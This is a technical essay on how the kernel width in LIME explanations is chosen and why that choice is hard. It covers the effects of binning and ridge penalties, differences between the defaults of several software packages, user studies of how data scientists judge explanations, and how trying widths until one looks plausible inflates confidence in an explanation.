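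*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses the distance the library actually uses. For a linear model, a feature's coefficient in the explanation is its slope times the difference between the feature's average in the instance's bin and its average over the other bins, each counted equally. The kernel width doesn't appear in this formula, so changing it can't reduce a feature's coefficient to zero.

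The distance measure explains the difference between the two results better than the main reason Garreau and von Luxburg give, which is that their earlier paper simplified the sampling by using the same mean and variance in every bin. Their later formula allows for that case too, and the width still drops out of the formula. When distance is measured on raw values, a wider kernel gives distant bins relatively more weight, which changes the average outside the instance's bin. With zeros and ones, the other bins are all equally far away, so the width changes their total weight but not their average.

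The number of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. In the test where going from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero, the training data were spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, an instance with a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the same instance falls in the bin from −2 to 2. That bin averages 0, as do the other four together, so the coefficient is zero for any slope. With four bins, an instance at −1 would get a coefficient of −3.33 times the slope, so the sign of a binned coefficient partly reflects which side of the average the instance is on.

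Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the width drops out of their formula for linear models. It also drops out for any additive model, meaning one that sums a separate curve for each feature. The cubic model above would therefore get the same coefficient at every width if it were binned. With default bins, then, the width affects the explanation only where features interact.

Interactions between features can still make a coefficient change sign as the width varies. Suppose the bank's model has four features, and having the same level of debt as the applicant raises the predicted risk by 0.3 if income also matches hers and lowers it by 0.2 if income doesn't. The coefficient for debt is an average of these two effects. At the default width of 1.5, income matches in 29% of the weighted rows and the coefficient is −0.05. At a width of 0.5, it matches in 71% of them and the coefficient is +0.16.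 Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a model trained on the Wine dataset, where one of the four coefficients they plotted changed sign. They recommend large widths to avoid this behaviour, and they consider the default satisfactory. But at very large widths, a coefficient depends only on how the model's average output inside one bin differs from its average over all samples, regardless of the instance's other features.

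### What goes wrong at small widths

A narrow kernel gives most rows almost no weight. This makes the coefficients noisy and lets the ridge penalty pull them towards zero.

The library minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients, with $\lambda = 1$. Narrowing the kernel reduces the weights but not the penalty. If $W$ is the total weight of the sampled rows, dividing the whole expression by $W$ shows that the penalty per unit of weight is $\lambda/W$. Agarwal and colleagues give the solution for a surrogate with a ridge penalty. With equal variances, it multiplies every coefficient by

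$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda/W}.$$

The average weight of a row, which comes from the proofs in *Explaining the Explainer*, is

$$\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2(w^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

Because of the exponent $d/2$, weight disappears much faster when there are many features. The table applies these formulas to ten standardised, unbinned features, 5,000 sampled rows and an instance at the data mean. The effective number of rows is the number of equally weighted rows that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted sample does. The figures are approximate, and single runs vary.

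| Kernel width | Total weight | Effective number of rows | Share of the coefficient left after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 2,206 | 4,460 | over 99% |
| 1 | 156 | 1,190 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 360 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 30 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 6 | 3% |

As the width falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the penalty goes from a minor correction to removing three quarters of each coefficient. At 0.4, the regression has effectively six rows from which to estimate ten slopes and an intercept. This is enough to explain why LIME failed at tiny widths even on Kopper's linear model. The penalty shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor here, so it preserves their order and signs, but the noise can change both.

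The total weight is even smaller for unusual instances. At a width of 0.5, it falls by another factor of five if one feature is two standard deviations from the mean.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that the coefficients go to zero as the width does, and a plot in the paper shows this. The penalty probably explains this too. The paper's formula for linear models doesn't contain the width, so those coefficients wouldn't shrink without a penalty, and the plotted runs used the library's default penalty.

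Tan and colleagues blame the combination of tiny weights and a fixed penalty for much of LIME's instability on images. Using a kernel based on straight-line distance, they calculate that an image with half of its 20 patches hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$ at a width of 0.25. With the angle-based distance that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, the weight would be 0.50, so weights this small shouldn't be taken as typical of the library's default.

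Tan and colleagues remove the wasted samples by sampling directly from the effective neighbourhood and giving every sample a weight of 1. At a width of 0.25, this direct version settled on a stable set of important patches with 200 to 400 samples. With weighting, the sets from two runs on more than 2,000 samples still had an overlap score of only about 0.4, where 1 means identical sets. Both versions estimate the same explanation, so the noise doesn't come from locality itself. Tan and colleagues also derive how many samples are enough for each version, and the number is exponentially larger for the weighted version. These numbers are upper limits on what each version needs, so the experiment is better evidence than comparing them.

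Agarwal and colleagues' tests on tabular data are consistent with this. They sampled around each instance in a bankruptcy dataset with variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the explanations stabilised after fewer samples when the variance was smaller. A smooth model is almost linear over a short distance, so a few samples are enough to estimate its slope. Their models were smooth neural networks, however, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a random forest, whose predictions change in steps.

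## Why is there no agreed way to find the right kernel width?

LIME's coefficients are average slopes over the effective neighbourhood. Every width gives a correct average for its own neighbourhood, so the formulas provide no basis for choosing between widths. In his textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood an unsolved problem and asks where the 0.75 in the library's default comes from. The problem remains unsolved for several separate reasons, some of which are weaker than they look.

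### Fidelity scores depend on the width

Choosing the width at which the surrogate fits best doesn't compare widths fairly, because the surrogate and its fidelity score use the same kernel weights. Changing the width therefore changes the test as well as the explanation. Almost any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough distance, so a surrogate with a narrow kernel will score well on most smooth models. *LIME and Neighborhood* makes the same point about extremely small kernels, where "local" refers to a single observation and many different models fit it extremely well.

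In the earlier example, the model squares one feature, the instance is at 2 and the samples are centred on it. LIME's slope is 4 at every width. R² is $8/(8+s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effective neighbourhood, so reducing $s$ from 2 to 0.5 raises R² from 0.67 to 0.97 without changing the explanation.

Molnar nevertheless lists the fidelity measure among LIME's strengths, and he is right as long as the neighbourhood is fixed. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses the measure this way to compare its own method, HF-LIME, with LIME at each of six widths. For a random forest on diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the root mean square error was 0.072 for LIME and 0.009 for HF-LIME. This is a fair comparison of the two surrogates at that width, but it isn't evidence that 0.1 is a good width.

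*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) considers coverage, the size of the region that the surrogate describes, alongside fidelity and complexity. Shrinking the region improves fidelity for a surrogate of the same complexity, but a surrogate that holds only in a tiny region isn't much use. In one test, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to samples from circles of four sizes around the same instance. One coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones. Accuracy and coefficients were nearly the same for the two smallest circles, and they leave the choice between them to the user. Including coverage makes the trade-off explicit, but the best radius still depends on how much fidelity someone is willing to give up for a larger region.

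An analyst could instead score every surrogate on the same test region, regardless of the width used to fit it. Laugel and colleagues did this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), measuring LIME's fidelity within a chosen radius of the instance. On half-moons data, LIME scored significantly worse at small radii than at large ones. This is good evidence that LIME was missing local behaviour, but the test radius also has to be chosen. With enough samples, the line with the smallest squared error in a region is the line fitted to that region, so choosing the test radius amounts to choosing the width.

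Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $f$ be the complex model, $G$ the family of simple models and $\ell$ the error at a point. The distance between the model and the family is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\,\max_{x}\;\ell(f, g, x)$$

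However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f, G)$ in some other neighbourhood. The proof is to find a point where the explanation has a large error and build a neighbourhood that contains it.

For the cubic model from the previous section, $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, every straight line is wrong by at least 2 somewhere between −2 and 2. The line with slope −3 matches the curve closely near zero, but at $x = 2$ it is wrong by 8. If the complex model is itself linear, $d(f, G)$ is zero and the theorem imposes no limit, which fits Kopper's finding that the width hardly matters for linear models.

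The theorem shows that no explanation is "best" until someone specifies a neighbourhood. It is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may lie far from the instance, where nobody needs the explanation to hold. It therefore doesn't prove that two sensible widths must disagree. The sign changes that researchers have measured are better evidence of such disagreement.

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the best method depended on the test. They used seven methods to explain 100 life-expectancy predictions made by a neural network. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, reasoning that the predictions should barely change if the ranking was good. LIME and four other methods did best when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise instead.

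### The model's outputs contain no noise

Statisticians face a similar choice in kernel regression, which estimates a curve from scattered data by fitting a line to the points near each value. Their accepted method is cross-validation, in which they hold out some observations, predict them from the rest, and keep the width with the smallest error. The explanation below of why this doesn't carry over to LIME applies textbook statistics and is not a published result about LIME.

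In kernel regression, each observed outcome is the true curve plus noise. A kernel that is too narrow follows the noise, and one that is too wide flattens the curve. With one feature, the expected squared error of the estimate at a point is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(m'')^2 h^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,n h}$$

where $h$ is the kernel width, $m''$ is the curvature of the true curve, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations per unit of the feature. The first term grows with the width and the second shrinks, so there is a best width in between. If the curvature is 2 and there are 100 observations per unit, the best width is 0.23 when $\sigma = 1$, 0.09 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.04 when $\sigma = 0.01$. Without noise, the second term disappears and the best width is zero.

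LIME is in this last situation, because most models always return the same output for the same row, and the analyst can query as many rows as the computing budget allows. The coefficients still vary between runs, mainly because the model curves away from the fitted line. But for a smooth model, that deviation also shrinks with the neighbourhood if the analyst samples near the instance. If the only aim is to match the model's behaviour at the instance, more samples always favour a narrower kernel. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach the model's gradient. Han and colleagues prove this limit for SmoothGrad as its noise shrinks.

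In practice, LIME fails well before the kernel width reaches zero, but the width at which it fails depends on what a given number of samples can estimate and doesn't show which neighbourhood is worth describing. Kopper's suggestion of using the smallest width with stable coefficients has the same problem, because drawing more samples would lower that width even with the same model and instance.

Holding out samples is still worthwhile. Han and colleagues recommend splitting them into training, validation and test sets. They know of no LIME implementation that does this, and without it a surrogate can overfit when samples are few. But the held-out samples also have to come from some neighbourhood, so a good fit on them at a given width doesn't mean that the width is right.

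For a smooth model, shrinking the kernel width towards zero at least gives the model's local slopes. For a random forest or other tree ensemble, every coefficient becomes zero because the model's output is flat between jumps. The surrogate's error is then also zero, so the most accurate local explanation is that no feature matters. R² is undefined because the output doesn't vary.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show precisely how little such an explanation conveys. They start with all the models in some class that could have produced the prediction, and remove those that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, and they measure complexity by how well a set can fit random labels. For decision trees of depth three,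 the gradient at a randomly drawn instance is almost certainly zero. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a split exactly at that instance, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

They prove that gradients are also uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, because such a function can have any gradient at one point and behave quite differently a tiny distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the analyst knows that the model's slopes are limited in size and change only gradually. Many neural networks may be smooth enough, but someone has to show this for the network in question.

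### Distance is also a choice

A kernel width can be interpreted only after the analyst has chosen how to measure the distance between two cases. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the width, the distance measure and the sampling strategy as settings that are difficult to tune.

If debt is in dollars and age is in years, debt dominates the distance, so the Python and R libraries rescale numeric features. This makes one standard deviation of debt count as much as one standard deviation of age, which is convenient but arbitrary. Molnar doubts that distances along different features are comparable at all.

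Rescaling can also change which cases are nearest. In dollars, an income of \$40,000 is closer to \$20,000 than to \$80,000, but on a logarithmic scale it is equally far from both. Changing the kernel width cannot undo this, because it does not change the order of the distances.

Categories make matters worse, because there is no natural distance between renting a home and owning one. *LIME and Neighborhood* describes a measure by Huang that adds the two kinds of distance together:

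$$d = d_{\text{numeric}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{categorical}}$$

The categorical part counts the features on which two cases differ. Huang recommends setting $\lambda$ to the average standard deviation of the numeric features, which is 1 after standardising. Switching from renting to owning then adds as much distance as a change of one standard deviation in income does when nothing else differs. In the bank's model, the first change might have almost no effect on the decision while the second determines it, or the reverse.

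With many features, distances also differ less relative to their size. The table shows how far 5,000 randomly drawn rows lie from an average instance when the features are standardised, independent and normally distributed. The figures follow from the chi-squared distribution.

| Number of features | Distance to the nearest row | Distance to the median row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
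| 50 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

With two features, some rows are almost identical to the instance, but with 50, even the nearest row is two thirds as far away as the median one. A wide kernel then gives most rows similar weights, while a narrow one gives nearly all the weight to a few rows that still aren't close to the instance. Kopper partly blames this effect for the lack of stable local explanations in the bicycle data. Correlated features reduce the problem because the data vary in fewer independent directions, but LIME's default sampling doesn't preserve those correlations.

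Kopper considers the distance measure the least arbitrary of LIME's settings. That seems reasonable for a few numeric features with similar distributions, but much less so for a typical credit file, which mixes amounts, dates and categories.

### "Local" can refer to several questions

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.50, and the risk its model predicts changes in steps as debt rises. For applicants like this one, the predicted risk is 0.60 when debt is between 0.7 and 1.3 standard deviations above average, and 0.45 when debt is between 0.3 and 0.7. When debt is below 0.3, the risk is 0.65, perhaps because people who have borrowed less have a shorter repayment record.

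The applicant's debt is 1. If she asks whether a small change in debt would affect her risk, the answer is no. If she asks how to get the loan, the answer is to reduce her debt to just under 0.7, so more debt looks harmful. If she asks how she compares with someone whose debt is average, her higher debt lowers her risk by five points. All three answers are true of the model and could reasonably be called local explanations, but they need different neighbourhoods, and a surrogate that answers one question well will mislead her about the others.

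Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* that researchers wrongly proposed methods before defining what an explanation was for. Their example is also a refused loan. The customer may want to know how she differs from similar people whose applications succeeded, whereas a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. Each need should have its own mathematical objective, which should then determine the neighbourhood.

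To support this, they compared six surrogate methods and found that each built its neighbourhood differently. Some sample near the instance, some look for the nearest point where the decision changes, and others switch features on and off. When the methods were applied to the same instance and neural network, their neighbourhoods covered very different parts of the data. LIME and KernelSHAP, a surrogate method based on game theory, also gave conflicting explanations of one prediction on the Adult dataset. A single case can't show how often such conflicts occur. The comparison of methods is stronger evidence because it shows that the designers agreed the surrogate should imitate the model locally, but not on what "locally" meant.

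Five years later, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a similar view of a much larger group of methods. They argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each defines importance through its own assumptions. For LIME, the main assumption is the distribution of samples that counts as local. Their proposed ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions would help readers interpret a published explanation, but the analyst would still have to choose the neighbourhood.

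### What changes once the question and scale are stated

One could reply that the width seems arbitrary only because analysts leave the question vague. Han and colleagues themselves say that once someone specifies the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected error there. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* defines a local explanation as a region paired with a simple model. The explanation is trustworthy only if the simple model is close to the complex one throughout that region.

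For some questions this works well. Suppose the bank wants to know how the applicant's risk responds when each of her four features varies by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effective neighbourhood should then have a standard deviation of $s = 0.2$. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives the kernel width,

$$w = \frac{s\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 - s^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature in the data. With standardised features, $w$ is 0.204, so the question determines the width. The library's default sampling would estimate the answer badly, though. The 5,000 rows would have a combined weight of about 5, and the ridge penalty would leave only a sixth of each coefficient. It would be better to draw rows directly from the chosen neighbourhood and weight them equally, as Tan and colleagues do.

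Once the bank has specified a region, much of the case against a right width disappears. The bank no longer needs fidelity to choose the neighbourhood, and a low fidelity score becomes useful because it shows that a straight line is too simple for that region. The zero-width limit doesn't matter, because nobody is looking for the most accurate fit at a single point. The loss of contrast between distances in many dimensions does little harm when all the rows come from near the instance.

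Setting a scale of 0.2 standard deviations on every feature is easy to program, but it doesn't solve the problem of units, because few people think in standard deviations. A loan officer might care about differences of \$2,000 in debt or one year in a job, and there is no small change from renting to owning. The analyst also has to decide whether income should change along with debt, as it tends to in real life. One kernel width can't express all of this, so a table with 50 columns may need 50 decisions.

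Stating the scale also doesn't guarantee that the explanation holds throughout the neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, provided that the model is differentiable and its slopes are bounded. LIME's output doesn't include such a limit. Its fidelity score is an average, so it can be high even if the surrogate is badly wrong in one part of the region.

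The reply also assumes that somebody has a definite question. A refused applicant who asks "why?" hasn't specified a scale, and different scales may give her different answers. Researchers don't always specify one either. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) sets LIME's kernel width to 0.1 "to preserve locality", but that reason would equally support 0.05 or 0.2.

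## How do practitioners set the kernel width?

Most of the evidence is indirect. Textbooks and papers offer advice, software provides a default width, and two groups of researchers have watched or questioned data scientists working with explanations. Those two studies describe how people judge an explanation, but neither reports how anyone chose a kernel width.

### Advice

Molnar's advice in *LIME* is to try different kernel settings for each application and "see for yourself if the explanations make sense". He regrets that this is the best advice he can give, and he recommends using LIME only with great care because of the neighbourhood problem.

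He doesn't define "make sense". It could include technical checks, such as whether a second run gives similar coefficients, but someone looking at an explanation will most naturally ask whether the features and signs look right, which is a judgement of plausibility. Verena Haunschmid makes this kind of judgement in the same chapter's section on images, which she wrote. A neural network labelled her photo of a bowl of bread "Bagel" with a probability of 0.77, and she calls the explanation very reasonable even though the label is wrong. She separates the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the prediction, but she judges the explanation by how it looks.

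In *BayLIME*, a variant of LIME that mixes prior knowledge into the estimates, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe the same trial and error as the best strategy available, but add that it "inevitably is subject to errors/bias". They support this brief remark with no example or experiment, so it counts as expert opinion.

Later they write that a few trials, for instance with cross-validation, are enough to find a range of usable widths. They need this range to measure how much an explanation changes with the width. This is compatible with their doubts about tuning, because ruling out widths at which the surrogate is mostly noise is easier than choosing among the rest, where an explanation can still change sign from one width to another.

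Kopper gives different advice in *LIME and Neighborhood*, although Molnar supervised the chapter. Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable coefficients, which doesn't require the analyst to have any opinion about the features. But Kopper concedes that expectations are hard to avoid. The chapter opens with kernel density estimation, which estimates a variable's distribution as a smooth curve and also needs a width. Kopper writes that this width is arbitrary without prior information, and that people can only judge it from their experience and expectations.

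This is tolerable for a density curve, since the analyst can see whether the curve is too jagged by comparing it with the data. Kopper thinks a neighbourhood is much harder to justify in LIME, where the model has many features and complicated associations.

### Defaults

If an analyst doesn't set a kernel width, the software uses a default, which varies by package. Python's LIME library uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

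*LIME and Neighborhood* gives the R package's default kernel width as the square root of the number of features, but the package's code multiplies that root by 0.75, as the Python library does. This code is from version 0.5.0 or later, so an older version may have differed. For Kopper's three-feature simulations, the multiplier lowers the R default from 1.73 to 1.30, which is still too wide.

An R user who keeps the default settings gets neither number. Version 0.4 made Gower's distance the default for tables, according to the tidymodels release notes, and the manual on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, also lists it as the default. For numeric columns, Gower's distance takes the difference between two rows on each feature, divides it by that feature's range, and averages the results. With this distance, the code skips the kernel and gives each row a weight of 1 minus its distance.

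The function still accepts a kernel width, but the width has no effect unless the user also changes the distance measure. An analyst could try five widths, get nearly the same explanation each time, and conclude that the explanation doesn't depend on the neighbourhood.

According to the changelog *lime 0.5.4*, version 0.5.0 added a setting that adjusts the neighbourhood under Gower's distance by raising the distance to a power before the code subtracts it from 1 to get the weight. Lowering the power narrows the neighbourhood, which is the opposite of what many users would expect. A row at a distance of 0.25 has a weight of 0.75 at the default power of 1, 0.94 at a power of 2 and 0.50 at a power of 0.5.

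The Python package DIANNA wraps the original LIME library but replaces its kernel width formula with a fixed value, which DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets to 25. LIME's formula would give that width only for a table with about 1,100 columns. On a table with ten unbinned features, the centre of the effective neighbourhood would lie 0.2% of the way from the data mean to the instance, so all instances would get practically the same coefficients. If the features were binned, any remaining locality would come from the bins.

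The table compares these defaults for ten standardised, unbinned features. The weights are calculated from the formulas, using the Python library's kernel for every row that has a width. For Gower's distance, the calculation assumes that each feature's values span seven standard deviations.

| Software | Width for ten features | Weight of a row one standard deviation away on every feature |
|---|---|---|
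| Python library | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| R package with Euclidean distance, according to its code | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| R package with Euclidean distance, according to Kopper | 3.16 | 0.61 |
| R package with its default distance | None | 0.86 |
| DIANNA | 25 | 0.99 |

Two analysts who kept the default width could therefore report different explanations of the same prediction because they had installed different packages. Xplique, another explanation toolkit, has a default width of 45 and uses only 150 samples. This width can't be compared directly with those in the table because how wide it is depends on the scale of the inputs.

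### What papers report

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compares LIME with two other methods on 32 datasets. It reports using a kernel width of 0.1 for all of them, even though they range from four to 1,776 features, and gives only a weak reason for choosing that width.

A fixed width has very different effects at those sizes. Suppose a row differs from the instance by 0.1 on every feature. A Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 gives that row a weight of 0.14 if there are four features, but about $10^{-20}$ if there are 92, roughly the average number of features in these datasets. The paper also uses 200 samples per explanation, while the Python library's default is 5,000.

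LIME's faithfulness scores varied more than those of the other two methods. These scores measure whether replacing the values of the features that an explanation ranks as important changes the prediction. The paper suggests that the likely cause is sensitivity to settings such as the kernel width. That is plausible, but the benchmark used only one width, so it can't confirm this, and estimating 92 coefficients from 200 samples could cause as much variation.

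Some papers give no width. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often LIME and five other methods disagree. In their appendix on the explanation methods, they report increasing LIME's sample size until the explanations stopped changing and settling on 3,000 samples for tabular data, but they don't mention the kernel width. Their check shows that 3,000 samples were enough at whatever width they used, but some of the disagreement between LIME and the other methods could come from that width.

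Amoukou and Brunel, Bladen and colleagues, and Koriche and colleagues did state their widths. But all of these papers are about explanation methods, and researchers who study those methods have more reason than most to think about the width. The papers are therefore poor evidence of what a hospital or a bank does when it uses LIME to explain a decision, and applied work may well report the width less often.

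### How data scientists judge the explanations they get

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and InterpretML's version of generalised additive models. They did not study LIME. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Generalised additive models are simple enough that users can plot each feature's effect separately.

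Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work. They built six such problems into a task based on census data about income, and watched eleven data scientists explore the data and a model with one of the tools. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four of the eleven noticed this problem, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

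Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. One participant tested the age pattern with a statistical comparison of means, got the same answer as SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The comparison used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to find the same pattern.

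The second part was a survey with 197 usable responses. About half the participants saw the tools' real output. The others saw plots in which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. If participants were checking explanations against what they knew about income, they should have found the rearranged plots less reasonable.

Confidence in the model fell, but ratings of the explanations did not differ between the two groups. The rearranged plots were nonsensical, yet they had no detectable effect on whether people thought the model was ready for deployment, and only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness low. One person who saw rearranged SHAP plots explained that a college education, a full-time job in the private sector and a spouse indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". More experienced data scientists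 were less inclined to favour deployment after seeing the rearranged plots.

These results don't quite fit the idea that people tune explanations until they look right. Participants reacted to implausible output, but they seem to have blamed the model rather than the tool. An analyst who reacts this way to an odd LIME explanation might look for faults in the model and never change the kernel width. However, the survey showed fixed plots, so participants had no setting to adjust.

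Krishna and colleagues came closer to the choice a LIME user faces, because they asked people to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, for half an hour each, who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

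Nearly all of them (24) thought that importance values from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest (21), the signs of the values (19) and the order of the features (18). Changing the kernel width can alter all three. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan refusal by the same model. Bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in the first and counted against it in the second. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second.

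Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people for the online study (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half of them from universities. Each participant compared five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset. The explanations came from LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Those who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, if either, and why.

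| Reason for preferring one explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in itself, for example because of its theory or because it is newer | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

Matching intuition could mean different things. One participant appealed to plausibility, thinking it unlikely that every feature had pushed the prediction in the same direction. Another noticed that one method gave weight only to age and race and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data, which is a legitimate way to learn from an unexpected explanation.

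The set-up may have encouraged people to rely on intuition. Krishna and colleagues told participants to assume that the prediction that the defendant was high-risk was correct, which makes an explanation full of reasons for low risk look wrong. Participants also had no access to the model, so they couldn't test either explanation, whereas a data scientist at work usually can.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they deal with disagreement in their own work. Fourteen had encountered it. Half of these relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite algorithm or the one with the best documentation, and another 36% described no way of resolving it. The paper's introduction combines the two groups and reports them as 86% of responses, which represents only 12 people.

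An analyst choosing between two kernel widths has fewer reasons to prefer one explanation than these participants had. Both explanations come from LIME, so neither has a better theory or a more recent paper to support it, and both suit tabular data equally well. The analyst can keep the default, compare fidelity scores or go by intuition. Of the 14 people who had dealt with conflicting explanations at work, only two proposed using a metric such as fidelity.

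## How can tuning by plausibility return the analyst's own expectation?

Suppose an analyst at the bank chooses the kernel width by intuition. He expects debt to raise the predicted risk of default and wants to check whether it does. At the first width he tries, LIME gives debt a negative coefficient. That looks like a mistake to him, so he tries a second width. The coefficient is now positive, and he stops. In his report, he presents the second explanation as evidence that the model treats debt sensibly.

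He has followed Molnar's advice to try different settings and see whether the explanations make sense. But he would have tried a third width if the second had also disappointed him. The more widths he was willing to try, the more likely he was to find one that produced the explanation he expected, however the model uses debt. His report leaves out the search and attributes the agreement entirely to the model.

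### How much the agreement is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. The model behaves as expected if more debt raises the predicted risk among applicants similar enough to this one for the bank's purposes. Before running LIME, the analyst thinks this is 70% likely. An explanation at any one kernel width gives debt the expected sign 90% of the time if the model behaves as expected, and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

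If the analyst fixes one width in advance and sees the expected sign, that result is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Multiplying his prior odds of 7 to 3 by this likelihood ratio gives 31.5 to 3, so his belief in the first hypothesis should rise from 70% to 91%.

Now let him try up to five widths, with independent results, and stop at the first one that agrees. He fails only if all five disagree, so the likelihood ratio for ending in agreement is

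$$\frac{1 - 0.1^5}{1 - 0.8^5} = \frac{0.99999}{0.67232} \approx 1.5.$$

His belief should rise to 78%, not 91%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of widths.

| Widths he is prepared to try | Chance of agreement if the model behaves as expected | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 | 87% |
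| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 | 72% |

These figures are right for a reader who learns only that the search ended in agreement. The analyst also saw the first width disagree. A disagreement followed by an agreement has a likelihood ratio of (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.56, so his belief should fall from 70% to 57% even though he found the explanation he was looking for. If the first width had agreed, the full ratio of 4.5 would stand, even if he had been ready to try four more. The harm therefore comes from leaving the disagreements out of the record.

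In practice, results from different widths are not independent, because similar widths give similar weights to the same rows and so usually produce the same sign. Trying a second width therefore adds less to the chance of finding the expected sign than it would if the results were independent. Suppose that half the time all five widths show the same sign and the other half they are independent. The ratio for an unreported search is then 2.2, and belief should rise to 84%. If the widths always agreed, trying five would be no different from trying one.

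Correlation also makes repeated agreement weaker evidence. Five independent agreements would have a combined ratio of over 1,800, while five copies of one result still have a ratio of 4.5. The correlation between widths depends on how far apart they are and how much the model curves. In the cubic example, where the slope changes from negative to positive as the neighbourhood grows, two analysts with opposite expectations could each find a width that satisfied them.

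Drawing more samples would remove the noise but would not solve the problem. With unlimited samples and no bins, each width gives the correct average slope for its own neighbourhood, so the explanation the analyst selects is true of the model at that scale. But he set out to learn whether debt raises the risk among applicants similar to this one, and he has learned only that it does at some scale. That is also true of many models that behave quite differently at the scale he cares about.

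### Selection does not require a biased analyst

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) quote the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias as the "seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs". Stopping at the first width that gives the expected explanation fits that definition and may well be a symptom of the bias. But the likelihood ratio of 1.5 calculated above doesn't depend on the analyst being biased. A script that tries widths until the debt coefficient is positive has the same ratio, even though it has no beliefs.

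Confirmation bias can also do harm when the analyst does not search over widths. An analyst who runs one preset width might dismiss an unwelcome sign as sampling noise and accept a welcome one without checking. Or he might have no firm expectation and explain whichever sign appears. He could say that more years in a job lower the risk because the applicant is settled, or raise it because she is stuck in a declining industry. If he would count either sign as sensible, agreement is certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

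Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the same selection problem can arise in hypothesis testing even when researchers perform only one analysis, if the details of that analysis depended on the data. *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, the version published in American Scientist, calls this "researcher degrees of freedom without fishing". An analyst who keeps the first kernel width because the explanation looks right has run only one explanation, but would have tried other widths if it had looked wrong.

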